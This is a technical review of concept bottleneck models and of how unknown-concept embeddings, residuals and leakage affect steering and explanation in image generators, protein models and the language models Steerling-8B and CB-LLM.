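# Unknown-concept and residual channels in concept bottleneck generative models and language models

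## Why named concepts are not enough for a model that generates

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with one layer whose units stand for things that people have names for, such as "bone spur" or "black wings". The network computes its output through that layer, so a person can read the units to see what the network has detected and overwrite them to see what changes. Forerunners for recognising faces and animals date from 2009. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its present form for deep classifiers, and other groups have since put such layers into models that generate images, proteins and text. A generator needs far more information than a list of named concepts can hold, so its designers add unnamed units and sometimes a residual term.

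### A classifier that goes through concepts

The classifier of Koh and colleagues consists of two functions. The first, *g*, maps an input *x* to *k* concept values, and the second, *f*, maps those values to a prediction, so that the prediction is *f(g(x))*. To turn an ordinary network into this form they resized one layer to *k* units and added a second loss. The jointly trained version minimises

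$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

where *y* is the correct answer, *c_j* is the label that a person gave for concept *j*, and λ sets how heavily mistakes about concepts count against mistakes about the answer. There is also an "independent" version, in which *f* trains on the true concept labels and never sees the output of *g* until test time.

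They tested this on 36,369 knee x-rays, predicting osteoarthritis severity from ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 bird photographs, predicting which of 200 species was shown from 112 attributes. The bottleneck made little difference to accuracy. On the x-rays, the joint model's typical error (root mean square error, on a scale from 0 to 3) was 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, it misclassified 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for the ordinary network.

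Unlike an ordinary network, a concept bottleneck model lets a user correct its concepts. A radiologist who sees that the "bone spur" unit has responded to an artefact can overwrite its value, and *f* then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with true labels, and correcting two concepts reduced the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they set λ to 0.01 on the same task, so that concept mistakes hardly counted, supplying the true values slightly increased the error. The units no longer matched the concepts they were named after, and *f* had learned to use their mismatched values.

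One number per concept is a narrow channel. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, widened it by giving each concept two vectors, both computed from the input: an active one for the case where the concept is present and an inactive one for the case where it is absent. The network also predicts a probability $\hat{p}$ that the concept is present, and it passes on the mixture

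$$\hat{c} = \hat{p}\,\hat{c}^{+} + (1-\hat{p})\,\hat{c}^{-}$$

Suppose the concept "black wings" has the active vector (2, 0) and the inactive vector (0, 1), and the network predicts a probability of 0.1. The mixture is 0.1 × (2, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9), which is close to the inactive vector. If an expert sees that the wings are black and sets the probability to 1, the mixture becomes (2, 0). Real models use longer vectors (16 numbers in one of the experiments), but the operation is the same. To make the later layers respond to such corrections, the training procedure replaces each predicted probability with the true label a random quarter of the time.

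Because the network computes both vectors for each input, two black-winged birds get two different active vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "has white wings" and found one cluster of birds with the concept and one without. Within each cluster, birds of the same species formed smaller groups. So the vector for a wing colour also carries a good deal of information about the bird's species. This extra information improves accuracy when the concept list is short, but it also means that the concept's name describes only part of what the vector contains.

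### What a generator needs beyond the names

A short concept list can be nearly enough for a classifier. Radiologists use the ten x-ray concepts in assigning the grade, and a model that receives their true values predicts the grade with an error of only 0.16. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition for a complete list as

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

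In words: once one knows the concepts *C*, the input *X* holds almost no further information about the label *Y*.

A generator's target is the image itself, so *X* replaces *Y* and the expression becomes *H(X | C)*, the uncertainty about the image that remains once its concepts are fixed. This covers every way two images with identical concept values can differ, and it is never close to zero. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats an input as the product of concepts and "nuisances". The word fits a classifier, which can discard the nuisances, but a generator has to produce them. A face needs a background, a pose and a direction of light as well as a hair colour.

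In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) call it unrealistic to expect a complete list of concepts for a generative model, so they gave their image generators an extra embedding for unknown concepts. One of their datasets has 70,000 photographs of faces, labeled for eight concepts. Eight yes-or-no concepts allow 256 combinations, so on average more than 270 photographs share each combination.

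Named concepts are not enough for generating text either. The concept "Mediterranean cuisine" makes some words more likely, but it doesn't determine whether the verb is singular or whether the next word should be "the". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far to name everything. The team, at the company Guide Labs, assembled a library of over 33,000 concepts for the language model Steerling-8B, but still gave the model many more unknown concepts than known ones.

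### Three places for the missing information

Training on the task loss encourages the model to pass missing information to the output by any route, including through the known concepts. When a concept unit carries information its name does not describe, this is called leakage, and researchers found it within a year of the first paper.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) describes models trained to grade x-rays with a single concept in the bottleneck. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained bottleneck models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as with all ten concepts. The single unit must have been carrying information about the grade beyond the clinical concept it was named for. When the concept part was trained without any signal from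 the grade, errors stayed close to those of the predictor given true values, which suggested this kind of training as a remedy.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that the remedy is incomplete. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained the concept part of a model on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". Then they froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using those two outputs. Neither concept is ever true in this data, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. This happened because the outputs were probabilities instead of yes or no. The predicted probability that a digit is a four depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it also depends on where the image lies among all the images. Concept embedding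 models use the same kind of probability to mix their vectors.

Joint training makes the effect much larger. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is positive if at least two hold. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network that receives the true values of two concepts reaches 0.875. A bottleneck model with labels for only those two reached 0.999. Either of its two units could also be used to predict the third, unlabeled concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

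That experiment contains both kinds of leakage that *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes: extra information about the task and extra information about other concepts. The second kind can help the model by providing a backup when one concept prediction is wrong.

A designer can also deliberately add unlabelled units, called unknown concepts, which training is meant to fill with whatever the known concepts miss. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this too, with one unlabelled unit for the missing third concept. The unit did not reliably learn that concept. Across repeated runs it predicted the concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and in some runs it held information about the two *known* concepts instead. In a separate test on digits, they forced the units to be uncorrelated but could still predict each concept from dimensions that belonged to other concepts,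 because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Koh and colleagues warned that a side route from input to output makes it impossible to intervene cleanly on a single concept, because the side route may also carry that concept. They suggested an adversarial loss to keep the concept out of the side route. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed this problem when they compared their own design with "hybrid" classifiers, whose bottlenecks combine ordinary concept units with unlabelled ones. The hybrids predicted concepts about as accurately as the other models, but correcting those concepts had little effect on the hybrids' answers.

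A residual is what remains after that. If a vector *h* inside the network is the sum of a known contribution, an unknown contribution and something else, then the something else is the residual, written ε:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Adding the residual ε back means that the network loses no information at the bottleneck, but the bottleneck then no longer restricts what passes through, unless training keeps ε small or stops the output from depending on it. Researchers can measure ε, but it has no units they can interpret.

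### Hidden states, logits and masked prediction

In a language model the vector *h* is the hidden state. The model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each position it computes one such vector, which summarises the token there together with its context. The output head then turns the hidden state into scores. It holds a vector $W_y$ for each token *y* in the vocabulary, and the score, or logit, is the product

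$$\ell_y = h^{\top} W_y$$

A further step converts the logits of all candidate tokens into probabilities. The head is linear, which is useful for a concept bottleneck because when *h* is a sum of parts, each logit is the sum of the parts' separate scores. For example, if the known concepts contribute 3 to a word's logit, the unknown concepts 1.5 and the residual −0.5, the logit is exactly 4.

Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens, whereas most language models learn by predicting the next token from the ones before it. For each stretch of training text, the procedure draws a noise level *t* between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability *t*, and scores the model only on how well it restores the masked tokens. To generate text, the model starts from masked positions and fills them in over several steps. Madsen and colleagues prefer this approach for concept work because a concept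 usually spans a phrase, and the model can predict several tokens of the phrase together.

### Steering and explaining are different tests

Steering means changing a concept's value or direction inside the model during generation to change the output. It succeeds if changing a known concept changes the output in the way the concept's name describes. An explanation lists active concepts, perhaps with weights, as the reason for an output, without changing the model. It is adequate if the listed concepts account for what the model produced. Reading concepts accurately does not establish that either steering or explanation works, because a network can hold information that it does not use.

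A good result on one test also doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. In his 2026 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a hybrid bird classifier with only 22 known concepts and 500 unlabelled units, a design that had earlier ignored corrections almost entirely. He added one loss term, the ordinary task loss computed after replacing every known concept with its true value. The model then responded well to correction, so it passes the first test. It also identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck model with the same 22 concepts. With several concepts corrected, it scored higher than the other model did with all 22 corrected. Much of its accuracy therefore depends on information outside the 22 named concepts, so a list of active concepts cannot account for its answers.

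Espinosa Zarlenga reads the result more favourably. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models' final layers. On average 4.31 of the five coincided, about as many as between two independent models trained from different random starts (4.45). This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the known concepts in the ordinary way, but weaker evidence about the other 500 units. Their weights may each be small and still have a large combined effect, and something must account for the gap of almost 26 points in accuracy. He also argues that when the concept list is incomplete, even a model free of leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's answer. An explanation of the model has to cover its answer, and the concepts in such a model determine that answer, right or wrong, even though they don't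 determine the species.

The opposite failure is also possible. Madsen and colleagues describe a hypothetical unit named "sports" that also encodes gender. The logit arithmetic predicts exactly what happens when someone changes the unit, so its numerical share of the output is correct. But turning up "sports" also changes gender in the output, which a user would not expect from the name.

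## An unknown-concept embedding in image generators

The image generators that Ismail and colleagues published in 2024 keep information about named concepts separate from other information. A pre-concept network turns the generator's input into a vector *h*. A concept bottleneck layer rewrites *h* as one vector per named concept plus one vector for everything else, and a post-concept network turns these vectors into an image. Only the networks around the layer differ between types of generator.

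### How the layer is built

A layer for *k* named concepts contains *k* concept networks and one unknown-concept network. Each concept network turns *h* into a concept embedding, the same mixture of an active and an inactive vector that classifiers use. The unknown-concept network computes one further vector from *h*. This vector has no label to match and no probability attached, so a user cannot switch it on or off. The layer joins all the vectors end to end:

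$$w = [w_1, w_2, \dots, w_k, w_{k+1}]$$

The last vector, $w_{k+1}$, is the unknown embedding. If each vector has *m* numbers, the bottleneck has *m*(*k* + 1) numbers. With eight concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the total is 144, and 16 of those belong to the unknown embedding. As in classifiers, the vectors for named concepts can also hold unnamed information.

To add a smile, a user sets the probability of "smiling" to 1, and the post-concept network regenerates the image with only that concept's vector changed.

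The position of the layer depends on the type of generator:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. The concept layer is the first layer of the decoder.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns random noise into images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. The output of the concept layer becomes the generator's input. Random noise comes without concept labels, so Ismail and colleagues added an encoder that maps labelled photographs to noise vectors. In StyleGAN2, a more elaborate GAN, the concept vectors feed every layer that draws the image.
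- A diffusion model starts from noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. It usually does so with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a small representation and then expands it again. The concept layer comes just after the middle block, where the representation is smallest.

The U-Net raises a complication. It also has skip connections, which carry features straight from the shrinking half to the expanding half. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write out the computation with these features as a separate term *s*. In simplified notation, with *e* and *g* for the two halves and $x_t$ for the noisy image at step *t*, it is

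$$(h, s) = e(x_t), \qquad \text{predicted noise} = g(w, s)$$

A diffusion model has two routes to the output that don't use named concepts. One is the unknown embedding, and the other bypasses the bottleneck.

### Three losses

Ismail and colleagues train the whole generator from scratch on the sum

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{con}} + \beta L_{\text{orth}}$$

The task loss is whatever the type of generator normally uses. The concept loss penalises wrong concept probabilities, and the weights α and β set how much the two added terms count. The third term is the orthogonality loss, which is the separation penalty in this design. For a batch *B* of training images it is

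$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{j \in B} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left| \cos\!\big(w_i^{(j)},\, w_{k+1}^{(j)}\big) \right|$$

For each image, the penalty is the average absolute cosine between the unknown embedding and each known one. Suppose the embedding for "smiling" is (2, 0) and the unknown embedding is (3, 3). They are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.71. If training turns the unknown embedding to (0, 3), they are at right angles and this pair adds nothing to the penalty.

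The loss is meant to protect steering by keeping the unknown embedding from also encoding the smile. A zero cosine rules out a shared direction, but the embeddings can still share some information. The loss does not constrain named concepts relative to each other, so "smiling" and "high cheekbones" can overlap. An earlier workshop version by Ismail and colleagues also had a "concept sensitivity loss", which they left out of the 2024 version.

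Only some training images need concept labels. Ismail and colleagues dropped the concept loss for unlabelled images, and a GAN trained with labels for about 20% of its images could be steered as well as one trained with labels for all of them.

### The steering test

For each concept, Ismail and colleagues trained a classifier on real photographs and required at least 98% accuracy on held-out photographs. They then generated images until they had 1,000 in which the classifier did not detect the concept. They switched the concept on and generated each image again from the same noise. The steerability score is the share of these new images in which the classifier detected the concept.

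They ran the test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, and on the bird photographs used in the classifier experiments. On CelebA they trained some models on the eight attributes that split the data most evenly and others on all 40. The comparison models are given the desired concepts in conventional ways. A conditional GAN (CGAN) and a conditional VAE (CVAE) take labels as an extra input. An ACGAN does the same and also has its discriminator predict the labels. For diffusion, the comparisons are classifier guidance, which uses a classifier's gradient to push each denoising step towards the concept, and classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the label.

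| Steerability (%) | Birds, 10 concepts | CelebA, 8 concepts | CelebA, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGAN | 5.4 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| ACGAN | 18.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| **GAN with concept layer (CB-GAN)** | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Diffusion, classifier-free guidance | 2.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Diffusion, classifier guidance | 2.1 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| **Diffusion with concept layer** | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| CVAE | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
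| **VAE with concept layer** | 10.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |

The concept layer has the best score within each type of generator, and its score falls much less as the number of concepts grows. From 8 to 40 concepts, CB-GAN drops by 2.5 points, while ACGAN drops from 9.2% to 1.2%.

But most interventions still fail. Even in the best case, about three out of four images that lacked a concept still lack it after someone switches it on. For the diffusion model with 40 concepts, about seven out of eight do. Ismail and colleagues describe an advantage of up to tenfold over conventional methods, but large ratios are easy to reach when the baseline is close to zero. On birds, the VAE with a concept layer succeeds 10.7% of the time and the conventional VAE 1.2%, which is about a ninefold difference.

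Success rates also varied widely between concepts. CB-GAN succeeded 53.7% of the time with "male", 30.5% with "wavy hair" and 25.8% with "smiling", but only 9.8% with "high cheekbones" and 8.2% with "mouth open". ACGAN did better on the last two (11.8% and 13.5%). Without "male", CB-GAN averages 18.6% and ACGAN 12.0%, a much smaller gap than in the averages over all five concepts.

ACGAN also overtook CB-GAN when Ismail and colleagues changed several concepts at once. CB-GAN's score rose from 29.3% with one concept to 36.0% with five, while ACGAN's rose from 7.5% to 55.0% and was higher from four concepts on. Every method scored higher when more concepts were changed, which is odd because that should be harder. Perhaps changing one concept makes others easier to change, since people who smile often have open mouths and raised cheeks.

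Ismail and colleagues changed "male" and "smiling" in 50 random images from the VAE and judged by eye that the images matched the new settings 87% of the time. On the classifier test, the same kind of model scored only 14.3% and 19.4% for these two concepts. Some of the random images presumably had the requested feature already, and leaving it in place would have counted as success. The classifier test excludes such cases, so it is better evidence about steering.

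### What each part contributes

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It passes real and generated images through a fixed image-recognition network and compares the statistics of the resulting features. With means $\mu_r, \mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_g$ for the real and generated sets,

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

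On CelebA, adding the concept layer moved FID (lower is better) from 9.0 to 9.1 for StyleGAN2, from 9.1 to 9.3 for diffusion, and from 8.4 to 8.2 for the VAE. On birds, StyleGAN2's FID rose from 16.4 to 16.7. So the full layer barely reduces image quality, even though eight attributes describe very little of a face.

To see which parts were responsible, Ismail and colleagues removed them from CB-GAN one at a time:

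| Version of CB-GAN | Average steerability (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 25.6 |
| Without the orthogonality loss | 19.9 |
| Without the unknown embedding | 16.5 |
| Without the concept loss | 11.0 |

Removing the unknown embedding also raised FID to 44.1. The paper does not report this GAN's FID before the removal, but all the complete models tested on CelebA scored below 10, so the increase was probably large.

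Without the concept loss, switching a concept on still produced it 11.0% of the time, which is surprisingly high because nothing in that version ties the "smiling" unit to smiles. This probably happens by chance, since an arbitrary change to the bottleneck produces a different face, and some of those faces will be smiling. If so, chance also accounts for part of the complete model's 25.6%, and the conventional methods, all below 10% on the eight CelebA concepts, may hardly be steering at all.

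It also seems odd that removing a vector nobody can steer makes steering worse. Leakage probably explains it.

Without the unknown embedding, the post-concept network receives only the named vectors, so training pushes pose, background and lighting into the vectors for "smiling" and "wavy hair". Switching "smiling" from inactive to active then also changes the scene. An unknown embedding stores the scene information separately, so the switch does not affect it. Adding the embedding without an orthogonality loss improves results by 3.4 points, and the loss adds another 5.7, presumably by discouraging the embedding from copying the named concepts.

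Poor image quality could also explain part of the drop. The classifiers used to score the steered images were trained on real photographs, so they may miss a smile in a badly drawn face. The ablation cannot separate the two explanations. It also covers only one type of generator, which leaves open how much the unknown embedding helps a VAE or a diffusion model. Ismail and colleagues list concept leakage as a limitation of the design.

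### Adding a bottleneck to a finished generator

Training a diffusion model with the concept layer took 240 hours on a V100 graphics processor. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, cut this to about 30 hours by starting from a finished generator and leaving its weights frozen. They split the generator into two parts, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and insert a small concept autoencoder between them. Its encoder *E* turns the latent vector *v* that comes out of $g_1$ into a concept vector *c*, and its decoder *D* rebuilds the latent vector from *c*:

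$$v = g_1(z), \qquad c = E(v), \qquad v' = D(c), \qquad x' = g_2(v')$$

This design also keeps an unnamed channel, an unsupervised embedding of 40 numbers. The rest of the concept vector has two scores for each yes-or-no concept, one for presence and one for absence, so eight concepts take 16 numbers. When the team looked at the images that most strongly activated individual unnamed dimensions, they found one dimension for sunglasses and another for earrings, neither of which was on the concept list.

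There is no orthogonality loss. Instead, Kulkarni and colleagues train the autoencoder on three kinds of objective:

- **Reconstruction:** the rebuilt latent vector and the rebuilt image should match the originals.
- **Concept alignment:** the named scores should agree with labels that an existing classifier assigns to the generated image, so the method needs no labelled photographs of its own if a suitable classifier exists.
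- **Intervention:** at each training step, the procedure picks a random concept, swaps its scores and generates the altered image. One loss requires the classifier to find the new value in that image, with all other named concepts unchanged. Another passes the altered latent vector back through *E* and requires the encoder to read the new values.

The swap doesn't change the 40 unnamed numbers. If the decoder relied on them for the smile, the altered image would keep its old expression and the intervention loss would rise. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that this implicitly discourages the unnamed embedding from encoding known concepts. Strictly, the encoder could still store a copy of a known concept there, but the loss discourages the decoder from relying on it, which is enough for steering.

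The benefit of the intervention losses depends on the source of the labels. With labels from CLIP, a general model that matches images to text, the two losses together raised steerability from 6.5% to 20.6%, but worsened FID from 9.9 to 12.8. With labels from classifiers trained on annotated photographs, steerability was 38.7% without the losses and rose only to 40.3% with them.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried steering without the decoder. This method searches for a small change δ to the latent vector that makes the encoder report the desired concepts *c*\*:

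$$v^* = v + \underset{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; \big[-L_c\big(E(v+\delta),\, c^*\big)\big]$$

Here $L_c$ is the concept loss and ε caps the change to any one number. The search takes 50 steps and uses a technique from adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that mislead a classifier. The search never uses the decoder *D*, so a "concept controller" consists of the encoder alone, trained only to predict concepts. Training one for the diffusion model took about 8 hours. But the image no longer passes through any concepts, so a concept controller is not a bottleneck, and Kulkarni and colleagues do not count the result as an inherently interpretable model.

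| Steerability (%) | GAN, birds | GAN, CelebA (8) | GAN, CelebA (40) | Diffusion, CelebA (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept layer of 2024 | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 | 13.8 |
| Concept autoencoder, swapped scores | 19.9 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 23.1 |
| Concept autoencoder, search | 45.1 | 59.9 | 58.3 | 37.5 |
| Concept controller, search | 49.3 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 41.8 |

Swapping scores works nearly twice as often as the 2024 layer on faces but does slightly worse on birds. The comparison is not controlled. Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce the 2024 results with the released code, so they used the published figures, and they judged their own images with different classifiers.

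The comparison within their own work is more reliable, and it favours methods that bypass the bottleneck over the design that produces the image from its concepts. With StyleGAN2 on birds, swapping scores succeeded in 10.5% of cases, while searching with the same autoencoder's encoder succeeded in 65.1%. So the encoder recognises the concepts well enough to guide a search, but the decoder often fails to change the image when a score changes.

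Image quality shows a similar pattern. Inserting the autoencoder into StyleGAN2 raised FID from 7.66 to 9.52 on high-resolution faces, while the 2024 layer raised it by 0.1 on smaller face images. The autoencoder design has no residual to restore information that the 56 numbers cannot hold, and the frozen generator cannot adapt to the loss. The concept controller leaves most of the latent vector intact, and FID after a search with it was 7.65.

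The classifier's results seem to reflect what people see. Kulkarni and colleagues showed paid volunteers about 100 images per concept and method. In images altered by swapping scores, the classifier found a smile in 65.9% and people found one in 77.3%. For "female", the figures were 17.0% and 17.7%.

### Later designs

Later papers differ on whether an image generator needs an unnamed channel inside the bottleneck, and on what form it should take. Oueslati and colleagues put a bottleneck in a diffusion U-Net and trained it with only a noise-prediction loss and a concept loss. Their model has no separate unknown embedding, but the part of the network that builds the new representation receives the original vector *h* along with the concept values, so unnamed information passes through freely.

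Oueslati and colleagues aim to edit an existing photograph as little as possible while changing a chosen attribute, and on CelebA they succeeded 97.9% of the time. The 2024 diffusion model succeeded only 13.8% of the time, but its task was different. Here the edit starts from a partly noised photograph, and guidance amplifies the effect of the changed concept. When they tried to add beards to women's faces, a rare combination in the training data, the success rate fell to 1.3%, against 74.8% for a method that uses an external classifier. They regard the low rate as faithful to the correlations in the data, but it is a failure for anyone who wants to control one concept independently of the others.

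*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues more generally against inserting a layer into a diffusion network. A GAN produces an image in a single pass, but a diffusion model runs the same network at many steps, so a bottleneck inside that network does not govern the whole process. The paper instead proposes building concept channels into the latent space where denoising takes place.

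Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, fill the unnamed channel with units from a sparse autoencoder trained beforehand. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal vector using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. They trained one with 65,536 units on CLIP's image encoder and scored each unit on how well it matched a describable concept and how well it steered a model's output. Only 18.8% were above average on both. They deleted the units with the lowest combined scores and trained a small named bottleneck beside the rest to supply missing concepts and repair the reconstruction. This improved steerability by an average of 14.5% across text and image generation. The unnamed units in this design have been screened for usefulness, unlike the unknown embedding of 2024.

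Martínez-García, Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues (2026) see leakage as the main problem. In *A Probabilistic Hard Concept Bottleneck for Steerable Generative Models*, they argue that the soft probabilities in existing designs let extra information through, which weakens steering. They replace these probabilities with hard yes-or-no values and test switching concepts off as well as on.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *EnCoBo*, go furthest and remove the unnamed channel from the bottleneck, arguing that such "auxiliary visual cues" undermine both interpretation and intervention. They report better control over concepts with competitive image quality, whereas the same removal damaged both in the 2024 ablation. The results probably differ because of the generator. EnCoBo uses the concepts to guide an existing generator through its latent space, rather than requiring a decoder to rebuild an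 image from concepts alone. The existing generator can presumably still supply the pose, background and lighting.

*Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) applies the 2024 design and the concept controller to molecules, which is possible because neither requires the output to be an image.

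## Unsupervised units in protein and fine-tuned text models

Two teams have put a concept bottleneck into a language model, one for proteins and one for text, and both kept a channel for information the named concepts miss. The protein model separates that channel from the named concepts with the same orthogonality loss the image generators use. The text model, which starts from Meta's Llama3-8B, uses an adversarial loss. Steering was much weaker in a version trained without the adversarial loss.

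### Filling in amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. A masked protein language model learns to restore hidden letters in these strings. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) built one with a layer in which each neuron stands for a named concept. Protein design suits this approach because biologists already have well-defined properties to use as concepts, such as a chain's weight or electric charge.

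These properties are quantities, whereas the image generators used yes-or-no attributes. The protein model therefore works with concept values rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, and it learns them with a squared-error loss:

$$L_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (\hat{c}_j - c_j)^2$$

If a property ranges from −2 to 2 in the training data, a protein with the value 1 gets the rescaled label 0.75, and a prediction of 0.65 gives a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. Without rescaling, errors in weight, which can run to tens of thousands of units, would be far larger than errors in charge.

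Such properties don't determine most of a protein's sequence. Shuffling a chain's amino acids doesn't change its weight, but it almost always ruins the chain's ability to fold. So the model also computes an unknown embedding, which can carry the context needed to choose the amino acid at each position. The cosine penalty discourages overlap between this embedding and the named concepts.

The mapping from concept values to predicted letters is linear. In simplified form, with $\tilde{u}$ for the unknown embedding, the logit of amino acid *a* is

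$$\ell_a = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat{c}_j W_{ja} + \tilde{u}^{\top} V_a$$

In the protein model, a single weight, $W_{ja}$, gives the effect of concept *j* on amino acid *a*. In the image generators a deep network reads the concept vectors, so nobody can tell from its weights what "smiling" does to a picture. Lysine, for example, is positively charged, so its weight from the "charge" concept should be positive. If that weight is 2, raising the concept from 0.3 to 0.8 adds 1 to lysine's logit, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected amino acid by about 2.7. If the weight were negative, a biologist could spot the mistake before generating anything. Ismail and colleagues present this kind of debugging as one of the model's main benefits.

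They trained versions with 24 million to 3 billion parameters and report perplexity comparable to that of ordinary masked protein models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i)\Big)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A model that assigns equal probability to each of the 20 amino acids has a perplexity of 20, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1.

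In the steering experiments, changing a concept's value moved the corresponding property three times as far as the baseline methods did. Unlike the success rate used for images, this measures the size of the change. It doesn't show how close the proteins came to the requested value or whether they still work. But anyone can calculate a protein's weight from its amino acid sequence and estimate its charge, so results for such properties need not depend on a trained model's output.

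Later protein work has also tried to steer an existing model through its features. *ProtSAE* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder with semantic guidance on a protein language model. It reports features that are more biologically relevant than those from earlier methods, and some potential for steering.

### Two sets of neurons and one linear layer

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an already trained text model, which took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Their model, CB-LLM, passes Llama's hidden state to two parallel layers. One layer has a neuron for each named concept, such as "sports news". The other has unlabeled neurons, which Sun and colleagues call unsupervised and which are another form of unknown concept. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the design as a hybrid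 bottleneck.

The concept neurons cannot take negative values. A negative value for "sports news" could mean that the text is about something else or that it is somehow the opposite of sports news, so the model sets all negative values to zero. A final linear layer then reads both sets of neurons. If $a_j$ are the values of the *k* concept neurons and $u_m$ those of the unsupervised ones, the logit of token *y* is, leaving out any constant term,

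$$\ell_y = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j W_{jy} + \sum_{m} u_m V_{my}$$

There is no residual. Information that neither layer encodes is lost.

The main part of training uses three terms. The concept loss $L_c$ is the cross-entropy between the concept neurons and the text's label, which is small when the right neuron is much more active than the others. The token loss $L_t$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong next-token predictions:

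$$L_c = \text{CE}\big(a(x),\, y_c\big), \qquad L_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{CE}\big(\ell(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),\, x_i\big)$$

The third term, *R(W)*, is an elastic-net penalty, which combines the absolute and squared sizes of the weights from concept neurons to tokens. It drives most of these weights towards zero, so each concept affects relatively few words. Sun and colleagues listed the ten tokens with the largest weights for each neuron, excluding meaningless tokens, and found that the words were closely related to the neuron's concept.

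*R(W)* penalises only the weights *W*, not the weights *V* from the unsupervised neurons. If both sets of neurons encode that a text is about sport, the model can reduce the penalty by taking that information from the unsupervised ones. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025) warns on its project page that the final prediction might rely entirely on the unsupervised layer. The concept neurons would then still detect sport correctly but have no influence on the text.

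### Training the unsupervised neurons against a classifier

To prevent this, Sun and colleagues added a small linear classifier *q* that tries to recover the concept from the unsupervised neurons. It trains on a detection loss:

$$L_d = \text{CE}\big(q(u(x)),\, y_c\big)$$

The unsupervised layer trains at the same time to defeat it. If the classifier assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ to the *C* concepts, the layer minimises the negative entropy

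$$L_e = \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \log p_i$$

This quantity is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. With two concepts, a confident classifier output of (0.9, 0.1) gives about −0.33, while (0.5, 0.5) gives −0.69. The layer therefore learns to produce values that leave the classifier undecided, and the classifier keeps looking for whatever trace of the concept remains. The full objective is

$$L = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + \lambda R(W)$$

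After training, Sun and colleagues discard the classifier.

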